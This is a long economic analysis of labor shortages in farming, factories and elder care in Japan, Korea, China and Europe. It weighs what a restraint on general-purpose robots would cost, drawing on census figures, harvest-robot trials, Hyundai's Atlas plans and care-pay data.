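The Japanese government counts "core farmers", meaning members of farming families who work mainly on their own farm. There were 2.4 million in 2000 and 1.036 million in the 2025 census. A 2026 survey found 987,000, with an average age of 67.7, according to *農業経営をめぐる情勢について* (2026), slides from the farm ministry. More than half were 70 or older and only 215,000 were under 60.

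The average age of core farmers dipped from 67.8 to 67.7 between 2020 and 2025. According to the ministry's 2026 white paper, the number under 50 fell by 12 percent over those years, but every older group shrank faster.

Core farmers, permanent employees and the working officers of farm companies together numbered 1.377 million in 2025. About 248,000 of them work for companies and other group-run farms, where two-thirds of workers are under 60.

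The ministry projects the number of farm businesses, while Koibuchi and Yamanaka project the number of core farmers. Like Misui's forecast for truck drivers, their projection assumes that recent changes in each age group will continue, in this case the changes between 2015 and 2020. For example, if there were 20 percent fewer farmers aged 70 to 74 in 2020 than farmers aged 65 to 69 in 2015, the next group to reach its seventies would also shrink by 20 percent. They also make a second projection using the median of the changes since 2005.

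| Projection | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core farmers, 2015–20 changes continue | 1.03 million | 760,000 | 562,000 |
| Core farmers, middle value since 2005 | 1.09 million | 853,000 | 661,000 |
| Farm businesses, ministry trend | 836,000 (actual) | 540,000 | – |

The figure in the first row was within 1 percent of the 2025 census count. The ministry's trend looks too steep. The number of farm businesses fell by 22 percent between 2020 and 2025, and another 22 percent fall would leave about 650,000 in 2030 rather than 540,000.

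In September 2025, Shinjiro Koizumi, then farm minister, forecast that the number of rice farmers would fall from 550,000 to 250,000 by 2030, according to AgNavigator's *Impending crisis* (2025). He was probably counting businesses rather than individuals, since the ministry expects 270,000 businesses to be growing rice, wheat, soybeans and similar crops by then. Many of the farms that close will have no successor, as is already the case for 59 percent of farms whose manager is 65 or older.

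### Europe's seasonal workers

Europe's farm managers are also old. In the European Union's 2020 farm census, 58 percent were at least 55 and about a third were at least 65. But for fruit and vegetable growers, finding people to pick the crop is often the more pressing problem, and in much of Europe they rely on migrants.

Germany's 2020 census counted about 275,000 seasonal workers, 29 percent of everyone working on farms. Many come from Romania and Poland to cut asparagus and pick strawberries. The United Kingdom, which used to rely on workers from the EU, now issues visas for stays of up to six months. It allowed 43,000 of these visas for horticulture in 2025, and many of the workers come from Central Asia. In Spain, strawberry growers around Huelva hire migrants who already live in the country and recruit Moroccan women on contracts that require them to go home after the season.

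Italian growers also depend heavily on foreign labor, and illegal gangmasters supply some of it. A 2016 law toughened the penalties for gangmasters and for the farms that use them. In 2024 an Indian laborer died near Latina, south of Rome, after a machine severed his arm. Prosecutors accused his employer of leaving him outside his home instead of calling for help.

European growers therefore face a different risk than Japanese growers do. Their pickers are younger but may find better work in their home countries as wages there rise, and a new government can cut the number of visas.

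### Why machines harvest rice but not strawberries

A rice field ripens more or less at once, so a combine harvester can cut every plant, shake out the hard grains and leave the rest behind. Land improvement and machines sharply reduced the labor needed per hectare of rice, wheat and soybeans from the 1960s, though a farm ministry summary shows that it has fallen more slowly since 2000.

Fruit and vegetables still take far more work. These Japanese figures, mostly from 2022, cover all the work on a crop, not only the harvest.

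| Crop | Hours of work per hectare per year |
|---|---|
| Rice | 220 |
| Cabbage | 770 |
| Lettuce | 1,340 |
| Mandarins | 2,220 |
| Apples | 2,500 |
| Green onions | 3,710 |
| Grapes | 5,220 |

Strawberries are hard to harvest by machine. They ripen over several weeks, so a picker has to come back every few days and take only the red ones. Stripping the whole plant would destroy the rest of the harvest. Many berries hang behind leaves or against unripe fruit, and the picker has to move the leaves aside, judge the color, cut or snap the stalk and put the berry down without bruising it. A machine that can only pick strawberries also stands idle once the season is over.

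Field vegetables are somewhat easier to harvest by machine. Automatic harvesters exist for some, but according to the ministry's slides they waste too much of the crop, and people still ride along to sort it. Engineers can't solve this alone, so the ministry also wants breeders to develop vegetables with more room for the blade. It wants better planting machines too, to space the seedlings evenly.

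Even a robot that could pick fruit perfectly would have trouble reaching and moving around hillside orchards. In the ministry's last survey, more than 20 years ago, 44 percent of the area planted with mandarins sloped by at least 15 degrees, compared with 8 percent for grapes. Even a small truck can't reach some of the terraces. The trees have wide crowns and often aren't in clear rows, so a machine would have to go around each one.

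### What harvest robots have achieved

Researchers have been building fruit-picking robots since the 1980s. Bac and colleagues reviewed 50 of them in *Harvesting Robots for High-value Crops* (2014). On average, the robots harvested 66 percent of the ripe fruit, took 33 seconds per fruit and damaged 5 percent. Performance had not improved in three decades, and none of the 50 had reached the market.

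Later robots were faster but still missed much of the fruit. *Robotic kiwifruit harvesting using machine vision, convolutional neural networks, and robotic arms* (Williams, Jones and colleagues, 2019) describes a four-armed machine that picked 51 percent of the kiwifruit in an orchard, at 5.5 seconds each. *Development of a sweet pepper harvesting robot* (Arad, Balendonck and colleagues, 2020) reports a test in a commercial greenhouse, where the robot harvested 18 percent of the peppers in the normal crop and 61 percent in the conditions that suited it best. Each pepper took 24 seconds, and about half of that time was spent moving the platform and putting the fruit away.

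The gap between 18 and 61 percent is the most useful of these results because it suggests that a grower could gain as much by changing the plants as by improving the robot. The success rates are out of date, as computer vision has improved a great deal since 2020 and a robot built in 2026 should do better. It is hard to judge how much better from makers' demonstrations, because the makers rarely count the fruit left on the plant.

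Whether a harvest robot saves a farm money depends on its speed and on how many weeks a year it works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person picks 20 kilograms of strawberries an hour and costs the farm €16 an hour, or €0.80 per kilogram. A robot runs 16 hours a day and tries to pick a 15-gram berry every six seconds. It succeeds 70 percent of the time, so it picks 6.3 kilograms an hour.

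| | Only strawberries, 12 weeks a year | Several jobs, 36 weeks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 1,344 | 4,032 |
| Yearly cost of the robot | €15,000 | €18,000 |
| Cost per hour | €11.16 | €4.46 |
| Cost per kilogram of strawberries | €1.77 | €0.71 |

The robot in the first column costs more than twice as much per kilogram as the human picker. If new software let the same machine prune, weed or pick other crops for another 24 weeks, it would be cheaper than the picker. That is the main economic argument for general-purpose robots on farms, where nearly all work is seasonal.

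But a faster single-task robot could come close. At three seconds per attempt, the strawberry robot's cost would fall to €0.89 per kilogram. Neither calculation includes the labor cost of picking the berries the robot missed.

### When American growers lost their pickers

In 1942 the United States began admitting Mexican men, known as braceros, to do seasonal farm work. By the early 1960s critics blamed the program for holding down the pay of American farmworkers. Congress let it expire at the end of 1964, which removed almost half a million seasonal workers from American farms.

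Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, examined whether American workers benefited from the end of the bracero program. They used archival records to compare states where braceros had done a large share of seasonal farm work with states where they had done little or none. If the program had been holding wages down, pay should have risen fastest in the states that lost the most workers.

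Farm wages followed much the same path in all the states, and the researchers found no measurable effect on the wages or employment of domestic farmworkers. They could also rule out the wage increase that their model predicted if growers could not change their methods.

Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California had spent years developing a mechanical tomato harvester and a tomato that was firm enough to survive it and ripened all at once. Few growers bought the harvester while braceros were available. Machines picked less than 5 percent of California's tomatoes for canning and sauce in 1964 and about 95 percent by 1968.

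Growers of asparagus, lettuce and fresh strawberries had no such machine. In the states that had relied on braceros, they cut production instead.

In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (2023), San found that after the bracero program ended, patents rose sharply for the crops that had depended most on its workers. But changes in farm values suggested that farm owners were still worse off.

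Unauthorized migration from Mexico also grew in the later 1960s. These migrants may have replaced some of the braceros, which would help explain why wages did not rise. Their arrival is less likely to explain why growers bought tomato harvesters, since growers with plenty of new pickers would have had little reason to buy them.

Growers who lose workers can raise pay, buy machines, grow something else or find new migrants. Restraining general-purpose robots would limit the second option and make growers rely more on the others. But the tomato harvester did only one task, so restraint would have left it on the market. The bracero case is therefore evidence that growers would lose little without general-purpose robots wherever engineers and breeders can redesign a crop for a simpler machine. They would lose more with crops like fresh strawberries, which people still pick by hand 60 years later.

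The case also suggests that growers adopt machines later when labor is cheap. If European governments keep issuing enough visas, growers may be slow to buy harvest robots even without a restraint, so they would lose less from one.

### Bigger farms and simpler machines

Japan's rice growers have coped mainly by merging farms. Between 2010 and 2020, the average farm growing rice, wheat, soybeans and similar crops expanded from 2.1 to 3.2 hectares. Jiji Press' *Japan Agricultural Entities Fall below 1 M. for 1st Time* (2025) reports that farms of 20 hectares or more now cover over half of the country's arable land. Companies and other groups run 5 percent of farms but account for 42 percent of sales.

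This may get harder as more family farms close, because fewer neighbors will be left to take over their fields. Koibuchi and Yamanaka also found no clear sign that farms that are already large keep growing. Land is badly scattered too. The ministry describes one rice farmer whose 16.4 hectares are divided among 70 plots, some of them 5 kilometers apart. Rice-growing companies made an average operating loss of 12 percent of sales between 2020 and 2024, and ended up in profit only after other income, presumably mostly subsidies.

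Single-task machines that can help these farms are already on sale. *食料・農業・農村政策の新たな展開方向* (2023), a set of government slides, lists a 100-horsepower robot tractor at ¥14.1 million and the standard model at ¥10.3 million. If labor costs ¥1,500 an hour, the robot tractor has to save about 2,500 hours of work over its lifetime to cover the difference, before interest and repairs. That seems achievable on a large farm but not on a family's two hectares. The same slides describe drones that spray lemon trees on steep slopes, and a company that supplies harvest robots and charges growers by the amount harvested.

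The average fruit farm grew only from 1.1 to 1.2 hectares in the decade to 2020. New growers have to wait years for their trees to bear fruit, then find many short-term workers for the harvest. The ministry's solution is to move orchards to flatter land and train the trees into shapes that machines can work with. The same approach worked for tomatoes, but converting an orchard takes much longer than switching tomato varieties, which a grower can do in a year.

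### What late robots would cost

The farm ministry has estimated how much land would go out of use by 2030 if farms kept closing and the remaining ones did not expand. Multiplying that area by the hours each crop needs gives a rough estimate of the labor required to keep the land in use. A full-time year here is 2,000 hours.

| Crops | Land farmed in 2020 | Land farmed in 2030 | Work on the lost land, in full-time equivalents |
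|---|---|---|---|
| Rice, wheat, soybeans and similar | 2.16 million hectares | 1.42 million | 81,000 |
| Fruit | 200,000 hectares | 110,000 | 100,000 |
| Open-field vegetables | 260,000 hectares | 180,000 | 31,000 |

The calculation uses the hours for rice, mandarins and cabbage to represent their crop groups. This overstates the labor in the first row, because wheat and soybeans take less work than rice. Even so, fruit would account for more of the missing work than grain, though the area of fruit land lost would be only about an eighth as large.

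These are upper limits on what robots could replace by 2030, and the loss from restraint would be much smaller. Larger farms will take over much of the grain land. Companies are already expanding into vegetables, and the ministry expects the effect there to be fairly small. Neither larger farms nor companies are taking over orchards on a large scale, so there are fewer alternatives to robots there. But even without restraint, robots probably won't be ready to work on mandarin terraces by 2030, so the orchards at stake are those that would close in the 2030s without robots.

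Japanese shoppers already pay more for fruit. Between 2014 and 2023, the volume of domestic fruit sold through wholesale markets fell by 29 percent, and the average price rose by 51 percent, to ¥467 a kilogram. Labor shortages explain only part of this, since some growers now bypass the wholesale markets and others have switched to more expensive varieties. The total value of sales through those markets still rose by about 7 percent, so the growers who remained did well.

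Imports would limit the damage in Japan, where food companies and restaurants already get about 30 percent of their vegetables from abroad. Importing more would keep prices down but make Japan more dependent on foreign harvests and often on foreign pickers. Imports are a poorer substitute for fresh fruit than for vegetables, because Japanese buyers choose fruit for its looks and give it as presents.

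Abandoned land is harder to replace. Japan had 6.09 million hectares of farmland in 1961 and 4.24 million in 2025. Much of the difference is now housing or roads, but some has gone wild. Lifting a restraint on robots in 2040 would come too late for a terrace that its owner abandoned in 2032, because clearing and replanting it would take years and might never pay.

In Europe, delaying harvest robots would mostly prolong the use of migrant labor. Growers would miss out on any savings from the robots, but pickers would keep jobs that often pay several times what they could earn at home. Counting only the growers' losses would overstate the net loss from restraint. Some of these jobs are dangerous, and some workers arrive in debt to recruiters or live under the control of a gangmaster. Robots might eventually eliminate the worst of these jobs, but the workers would lose their wages. Labor inspectors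 could make the work safer much sooner without eliminating the jobs.

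## Factories in Korea, China and Germany

Fruit growers still lack robots that can do the work, but carmakers have used robots for more than half a century. South Korea has about one industrial robot for every nine factory workers, yet nearly three million Koreans work in production jobs. General-purpose robots would be useful in the country's factories mainly for the work that people still do.

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, published the latest densities in November in *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). The installation figures come from the federation's September release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

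| | Density, 2024 | Density, 2025 | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | 449 | 469 | Under 25,000 | −8% |
| Japan | 446 | 452 | 36,200 | −19% |
| China | 166 | 193 | 354,000 | +20% |
| World | 132 | 152 | Over 600,000 | +11% |

A country's robot density depends as much on its worker count as on its robot count. In *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), the federation ranked China third. A year later it switched to newer Chinese labor data, and China dropped to 22nd. The federation reports that China had about 2 million robots at the time, so a density of 166 robots per 10,000 workers implies some 120 million factory workers. Korea's 13 percent fall in 2025 may also reflect revised labor data, since Korean factories kept installing robots at close to their usual rate.

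### What is still done by hand

Conventional robots are good at repeating a movement on parts that always arrive in the same place. A few industries have a lot of this work. The electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries installed 72 percent of China's new robots in 2025, according to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Even a car plant with many welding robots usually has people in final assembly, who lean into the body to fit carpets, seats and trim that vary from one car to the next. Wiring is especially awkward because a cable bends differently each time, and someone has to thread it through the frame and push the plug until it clicks.

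Many other workers load and unload machines. They take a rough casting out of a bin, clamp it in a lathe, wait, and take out the finished part. A robot can do this easily if the part never changes. In small firms parts change often, and preparing the robot for each new one can cost more than the robot saves in wages.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a German workshop pays €30 an hour for someone to load a milling machine, and a batch of 500 parts takes 25 hours to load, so the labor costs €750. If an engineer charges €5,000 for a gripper and a program to suit that part, the workshop must run the batch seven times to recover the fee, not counting the price of the robot. If the robot could learn the part for €500, the first batch would cover that expense.

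A general-purpose robot, which need not have legs, would therefore be worth most to factories that make many different products in small numbers. The federation says that AI and easier programming are already making robots cheaper to set up and opening new uses for them. A restraint that also covered adaptable robot arms would hurt manufacturers far more than a ban on humanoids alone.

People still do a large amount of manual work. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which introduces a set of test tasks for industrial robots, counts 2.9 million production workers in Korea, 8.4 million in Japan and 5.9 million in the European Union. In the occupations closest to handling goods, it counts 3.9 million people in Korea, 5.1 million in Japan and 5.3 million in the European Union, though the Japanese figure includes cleaners and the Korean one covers all elementary work.

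### Hyundai's plan for Atlas

Hyundai, which owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, presented its new Atlas humanoid in January 2026. It plans to use Atlas at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028, starting with parts sequencing, which means arranging parts in the order the assembly line needs them. Hyundai wants the robots to assemble components by 2030, according to BGR's *Hyundai Union Is Fighting Humanoid Robots Joining The Workforce*.

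Atlas weighs 90 kilograms and runs for about four hours on its batteries, or two if it lifts heavy things continuously. It can change its own batteries in three minutes, so with charged spares at hand it would lose less than 3 percent of its working time. BGR nevertheless treats the battery life as a limitation.

Hyundai also plans an American factory that can make 30,000 robots a year. It intends to use about 25,000 Atlas robots at Hyundai and Kia plants around the world over the next few years, according to Lee Min-hyung's *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (2026). Even if all of them went to Korea, the country would have fewer than one for every hundred production workers.

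At an investor meeting on August 26, Hyundai confirmed that it plans to deploy Atlas robots at its HMGMA plant in 2028, but gave no figures for the number of robots, the savings or the investment, according to 김 (2026), in *'아틀라스' 상용화 청사진 제자리...현대차 "2028년 HMGMA 배치"만 재확인*. The company is still collecting the data it would need to work out whether the robots pay for themselves.

Hyundai's union calculates that three workers covering a full day cost the company 300 million won a year, or about $204,000, and fears that one robot could replace all three. But Hyundai's Korean lines run two shifts, so a robot as fast as a person would save two salaries, or 200 million won a year. *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant* (Chea, 2026) gives a market estimate of 200 million won for an Atlas. At that price, the robot would pay for itself in a year. At half a person's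 speed it would take two years, and repairs, power and supervision would lengthen both payback times.

Nobody outside Hyundai can check those speeds yet. A rival humanoid, Figure 02, has spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it reportedly handled 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours. That is one part every 50 seconds, a useful pace for a simple task. Chea also reports that it worked ten hours every weekday, or about 2,400 hours over 11 months, so the robot was either idle for half that time or started much later. How much labor it saved depends on how often people had to step in.

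### Why the Korean union objected

In January Hyundai's union, which has almost 40,000 members, said it would not allow a single humanoid onto a production line without its agreement. Korea may be short of workers, but Hyundai should have little trouble filling vacancies, because average pay there is 100 million won by the union's count. That pay also gives members much to lose, and a national labor shortage does not protect them if their next jobs are at small suppliers that pay far less.

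Hyundai's Korean workers also feared losing work to the company's plant in Georgia. According to The Free Press Journal's *Hyundai Motor Labour Union Vows To Block Humanoid Robots Without Prior Approval* (2026), the union said that two Korean plants were already short of work because Hyundai was moving production to Georgia. The company plans to raise the Georgia plant's output from under 100,000 vehicles a year to 500,000 by 2028.

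By June the union was preparing to use a strike to win job guarantees, as Lee Min-hyung reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (2026). Hyundai said in July that the dispute was about pay and conditions and had nothing to do with humanoids, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. Both accounts are partly true. The union also wanted a bonus equal to 30 percent of the previous year's net profit, and large bonuses at Korean chipmakers had raised its members' hopes.

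Strikes at Hyundai Motor, including the first full-day strike in ten years, stopped the lines for 120 hours across the two shifts. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal* reports an industry estimate that the company lost 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales. Hyundai put the loss at "more than 1 trillion won", according to Lee Min-hyung's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026). Pay was a large part of the dispute, so neither figure measures the cost of opposition to robots.

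In the August settlement, the union accepted that Hyundai needs AI and robotics to stay competitive. In return, the company promised to keep the union informed about new technology and to hire 200 production workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 more in 2028, a total equal to 1.3 percent of the union's membership. It also agreed to apply any legal rise in the retirement age without wider pay cuts for older staff. Hyundai will hold more talks about jobs when it starts new businesses, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor's South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026). None of the reported terms gives the union a veto over robots. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal* reports a 61.5 percent vote in favor.

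Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics, told Chea that German unions understand the benefits of humanoids and support them. But she represents robot makers, and the German carmakers' trials that Chea describes took place in South Carolina and Hungary.

Hyundai will first use Atlas, the robot that worries its Korean workers, outside Korea, where Korean restrictions would not apply. If Korea kept Atlas out and the United States did not, Hyundai would have one more reason to build cars in Georgia.

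### China's missing workers and jobless graduates

China's working-age population is shrinking, and the federation expects labor shortages to sustain demand for robots there. But China also has more factory workers than any other country. *HolidayFactory 1.0* cites 2020 census data showing that 15.8 percent of employed people had production occupations. That is roughly 119 million of the about 750 million people employed.

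The official unemployment rate for 16- to 24-year-olds in China's cities, excluding students, was 18.9 percent in August 2025. Some of the unemployed are graduates who do not want to work on an assembly line, so a factory can have vacancies in a city where many young people are out of work. A robot that filled one of those vacancies would displace nobody, but in another plant it might replace a 50-year-old migrant worker with little schooling and little or no pension. Both cases will probably be common in Chinese factories. The benefit of filling vacancies with robots is smaller than it looks if better pay or conditions would have attracted some of the graduates.

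China's target of 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by the end of 2026 is hard to check. UBTech, one of the country's leading makers, had more than 500 preorders in January, according to Chea, and had placed dozens of robots at plants run by Geely, Volkswagen and Audi. Delivering 500 robots would meet 5 percent of the target. Other companies' sales would not show whether China had met the rest, because customers also buy humanoids for research, teaching and shows. It is also unclear whether a robot that a carmaker is still training counts as being in commercial use.

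Hitting the target would add little to the labor supply. Ten thousand humanoids would equal less than 3 percent of the number of industrial robots China installed in 2025, and there would be one for every 12,000 factory workers. The data they collected would matter more than their labor.

### Germany's skilled-worker gap

German manufacturers have been cutting jobs while complaining that they cannot find skilled workers. Both can be true because the usual measure of shortages, from the employer-funded German Economic Institute, treats each occupation separately. It counts the vacancies for which there is no qualified unemployed person. If firms want 100 electricians and 60 are looking for work, the shortage is 40, even if 500 machine operators are unemployed.

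General-purpose robots would first take over operators' work. In small firms where a trained machinist spends half the day loading machines, they could ease the shortage of skilled workers by freeing the machinist for other tasks. But the robots would also need maintenance technicians, who are among the workers German firms struggle to hire. The gain would be greatest if a machinist could teach the robot to handle a new part without calling an engineer.

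Firms may not buy robots even when they are short of skills. German factories installed 8 percent fewer robots in 2025 than the year before, and Japanese factories installed 19 percent fewer. A manufacturer with few orders has little reason to invest in people or machines, so restraining robots during a slump would do less economic harm than restraining them during a boom.

### What factory robots did to jobs

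A robot takes over tasks that people used to do, but it can also lower the price of the product, so the factory sells more and needs more people for the remaining tasks. Which effect is larger has varied by country.

In Japan, robots seem to have added jobs. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) used robot prices from 1978 to 2017 to examine whether employment grew faster in industries whose robots had become cheaper. When welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, carmakers, which do a lot of welding, had more reason to automate than makers of electrical machinery, which do more assembly.

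RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, summarized an earlier version of the study, which found that a 1 percent fall in the price of robots led to 1.54 percent more robots and 0.44 percent more employment. That is about 0.3 percent more employment for each 1 percent more robots. Local labor markets with more robots also gained jobs.

This method assumes that robot prices fell for reasons unrelated to how well the buyers were doing. If booming carmakers ordered so many welding robots that the price came down, some of the jobs attributed to robots would be due to the boom. The result may also be specific to Japan. ITIF (2021), an American think tank, notes that the researchers suggested strong domestic demand for robots could explain it.

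Dauth and colleagues compared local areas in Germany whose industries had adopted robots at different rates between 1994 and 2014. Each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). But total local employment held roughly steady because service firms hired more people. Factory workers mostly kept their jobs, though often with different tasks. Manufacturers instead hired fewer young people, which is a much smaller problem when there are fewer young people to hire.

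American and Chinese workers did worse. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand American workers between 1990 and 2007 cut the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. Giuntella, Lu and Wang followed Chinese households over several years and compared people in places with different industries. Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), employment was 7.5 percent lower and hourly earnings were 9 percent lower. Less educated workers bore most of the loss, and older workers were more likely to retire early.

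The four results are consistent with the idea that robots do less harm where labor is scarce, but they come from different periods and methods, and Germany's strong job protection could explain its result just as well. Growth in one place can also come at another's expense. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) cites studies showing that French and Spanish firms that bought robots expanded while their competitors shrank. The review also cites evidence that robots reduced work injuries in Germany and the United States, a benefit that employment figures leave out.

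### How much carries over to general-purpose robots

All this evidence comes from conventional robots. People still have to bring parts to a welding arm, check its welds and fit the doors, so when a Japanese carmaker sold more cars, it needed more people. If humanoids could do those jobs too, a carmaker with rising sales might buy more humanoids and hire few people. German service firms took on the labor that factories no longer needed, but general-purpose robots could eventually work in warehouses and hotels as well. Japan's 0.28 percent is therefore a poor guide to what thousands of Atlas robots would do. But the workforce is now shrinking in all three countries, which leaves more vacancies for anyone a robot displaces.

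If general-purpose robots could do 5 percent of the work of today's production workers in 2035, that would be the work of about 150,000 people in Korea, 420,000 in Japan and 6 million in China. The loss from restraint would be well below the value of that labor because manufacturers, unlike care homes, can install more single-task machines, import parts or move production abroad. Manufacturers would also lose little before 2028, when Hyundai's first robots are due to start sorting parts.

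The safety benefit of restraining robots would also be larger in factories than in care homes, because loading a lathe or wiring a car is much closer than bringing tea to the work robots would do in Binder's automated economy.

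## Whether a labor shortage is a hard limit or a sign of low pay

Hyundai pays well and can fill its jobs in Korea, while Japanese nursing homes and trucking companies pay less than the average employer and struggle to hire. They may be offering too little, in which case robots are worth less than forecasts of worker shortages suggest, because higher pay could fill many of the same vacancies. Or raises may only move workers between industries. Any one industry can hire staff away from the rest, but they can't all fill their vacancies this way while the working-age population is shrinking.

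### What economists mean by a shortage

In a 1957 study of American engineers and scientists, David Blank and George Stigler said a shortage exists when the number of workers available grows more slowly than the number employers want at recent pay. A shortage in an occupation should make its pay rise faster than pay in other occupations. Engineers' pay had not risen faster, so Blank and Stigler doubted that there was a shortage of engineers.

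Kenneth Arrow and William Capron replied in 1959 that pay takes time to adjust. An employer has to notice that its offers are too low, and may have to raise the pay of its existing staff as well. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, vacancies can last for years even though pay is rising.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a city's care homes pay carers ¥300,000 a month. At that wage the homes want 1,000 carers, but only 820 people are willing to do the work. Each raise of ¥10,000 attracts 20 more people and reduces the number of carers the homes can afford by 10. The shortage of 180 shrinks by 30 with each raise and disappears at ¥360,000, where the homes employ 940 carers. Higher pay has filled 120 of the vacancies. The homes have cut the other 60 because they can't afford them, though their residents need as much help as before.

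Suppose that aging adds 30 to the number of carers wanted every year. Pay then has to rise by another ¥10,000 each year to keep up. If the homes raise pay by that much only when they have 60 vacancies, they will always have about 60 vacancies. This is the shortage that Arrow and Capron described. If a government instead holds pay at ¥300,000, the gap starts at 180 and grows by 30 every year.

### Care fees as a fixed price

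Japan's government sets the fees that fund carers' wages, though not the wages themselves, and revises those fees every three years. Users generally pay 10 percent of the fees (Kondo 2019, *Impact of Increased Long-Term Care Insurance Payments on Employment and Wages*). The rest comes half from taxes and half from insurance premiums paid by people aged 40 and over. A care home that can't find night staff therefore can't raise its fees to offer them more. In a 2025 survey cited by the health ministry, 62 percent of care providers said that fees were too low for them to offer adequate pay, though providers have a reason to say so because they would benefit from higher fees.

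How far carers' pay lags depends on the comparison. The gap of more than ¥60,000 a month that The Japan News reported comes from a care workers' union. The health ministry's figures for 2025, which include bonuses and leave out managers, are ¥314,000 for carers and ¥396,000 for all industries, a gap of ¥82,000. But for many carers the realistic alternative is a small local firm, and firms with fewer than 100 employees paid an average of ¥342,000, only ¥28,000 more than carers' pay.

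Care employers had 4.25 openings for every applicant in December 2024, compared with 1.22 across all occupations, according to BusinessWorld's *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's aging population*. Health ministry figures for June 2026 show 3.76 openings per applicant in care and 1.01 overall. The care ratio was 8.12 in Tokyo, where many other employers compete for the same people, and 1.95 in rural Akita. These ratios leave out everyone already in a job, so a ratio of four does not mean that homes have a quarter of the staff they need.

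Blank and Stigler's test gives a mixed result for care. Carers' pay rose from 71 percent of the all-industry average in 2008 to 77 percent in 2019, as it should in a shortage. Between 2020 and 2025 it fell from 83 percent to 79 percent, while openings stayed close to four per applicant. The two periods are hard to compare because the all-industry figure dropped abruptly in 2020. Still, the recent pattern looks more like the government holding pay down than a market adjusting slowly.

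### What happened when fees rose

If low fees cause the shortage, raising them should bring in more carers. Kondo tested this with a 2012 change in the extra amounts the insurance pays in places with high labor costs. The change in the home-visit fee ranged from −2.8 to +4.2 percent, depending on the municipality. She followed home-visit services, day centers and group homes for people with dementia from 2009 to 2014 and compared places where fees rose with those where they did not.

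Neither employment nor carers' monthly earnings or hours increased where fees rose. The insurance did pay out more, so the money reached the providers. Bonuses may have risen a year later. Kondo describes an earlier study by Ueno and Hamaaki of a 2009 fee rise in central Tokyo. It also found no change in regular pay, but bonuses rose and fewer staff left after a year.

The 2012 change was too small to rule out a benefit from much higher pay. Labor makes up about 70 percent of the cost of a home visit, so the largest increase could have paid for a raise of only 6 percent. American studies tend to find that nursing homes hire more staff when Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, pays the homes more. Some of those studies examined subsidies that homes had to pass on to their workers.

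### The pay supplements of 2024 to 2026

Japan now pays much of the new money as a supplement that providers must spend on wages. The supplement is calculated as a percentage of their fees.

- In June 2024 the government merged three older supplements and raised the rates, aiming for increases in base pay of 2.5 percent that fiscal year and 2 percent the next.
- A one-time grant from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget gave providers about ¥54,000 per full-time carer for pay or better working conditions.
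- From December 2025 to May 2026, a temporary subsidy provided ¥10,000 a month for all care staff and up to ¥9,000 more for carers.
- In June 2026 permanent supplements replaced that subsidy. Carers can gain up to ¥19,000 a month, including ¥2,000 from normal annual raises. The full amount goes only to providers that take steps such as sharing care plans electronically or adopting labor-saving technology.

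The ministry's surveys appear to overstate how much these policies raised carers' pay. They show average pay rising by 4.3 percent between September 2023 and September 2024, but they follow people who stay with the same employer, so the figure includes normal raises for experience and leaves out the lower pay of newcomers. The gains the ministry has credited to its measures since 2009 add up to about ¥113,000 a month, yet the average carer's monthly pay was only ¥59,000 higher in 2025 than in 2008.

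Other employers were also raising pay. In 2024, average pay rose by 4.6 percent across all industries but by 1 percent for carers. In 2025, carers' pay rose by 3.6 percent, compared with 2.6 percent across all industries. The size of the care workforce did not change in fiscal 2024, and it is too early to judge the effect of the 2026 raises.

Keeping carers is no longer the main problem. The share leaving their jobs each year fell from 21.6 percent in 2007 to 12.4 percent in 2024, below the all-industry rate of 14.2 percent. Over the same period, yearly hiring fell from 27.4 to 14.3 percent of the care workforce. Former care workers cite bad relations with colleagues more often than low pay as their reason for leaving, but nobody asked people who never took a care job why they chose other work.

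### What it would cost to match average pay

Japan has the equivalent of about 1.63 million full-time carers. Giving each of them another ¥82,000 a month would cost ¥1.6 trillion a year, or ¥1.84 trillion if employers' social insurance contributions add 15 percent. The 2024 fee revision provides a basis for converting this into a fee increase. It raised fees by 1.59 percent and cost the national government ¥43.2 billion. The national government pays a quarter of what remains after users pay their 10 percent, so each 1 percent increase in fees costs about ¥120 billion in total.

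| Pay to match | Raise per month | Cost per year | Increase in fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with fewer than 100 staff | ¥28,000 | ¥0.63 trillion | 5% |
| The union's all-industry figure | ¥60,000 | ¥1.35 trillion | 11% |
| The ministry's all-industry figure | ¥82,000 | ¥1.84 trillion | 15% |

For comparison, the June 2026 revision raised fees by 2.03 percent. In the most expensive case, users would pay about ¥180 billion and taxpayers ¥830 billion. Another ¥830 billion would come from premiums, or about ¥900 a month for each of the roughly 78 million people aged 40 and over.

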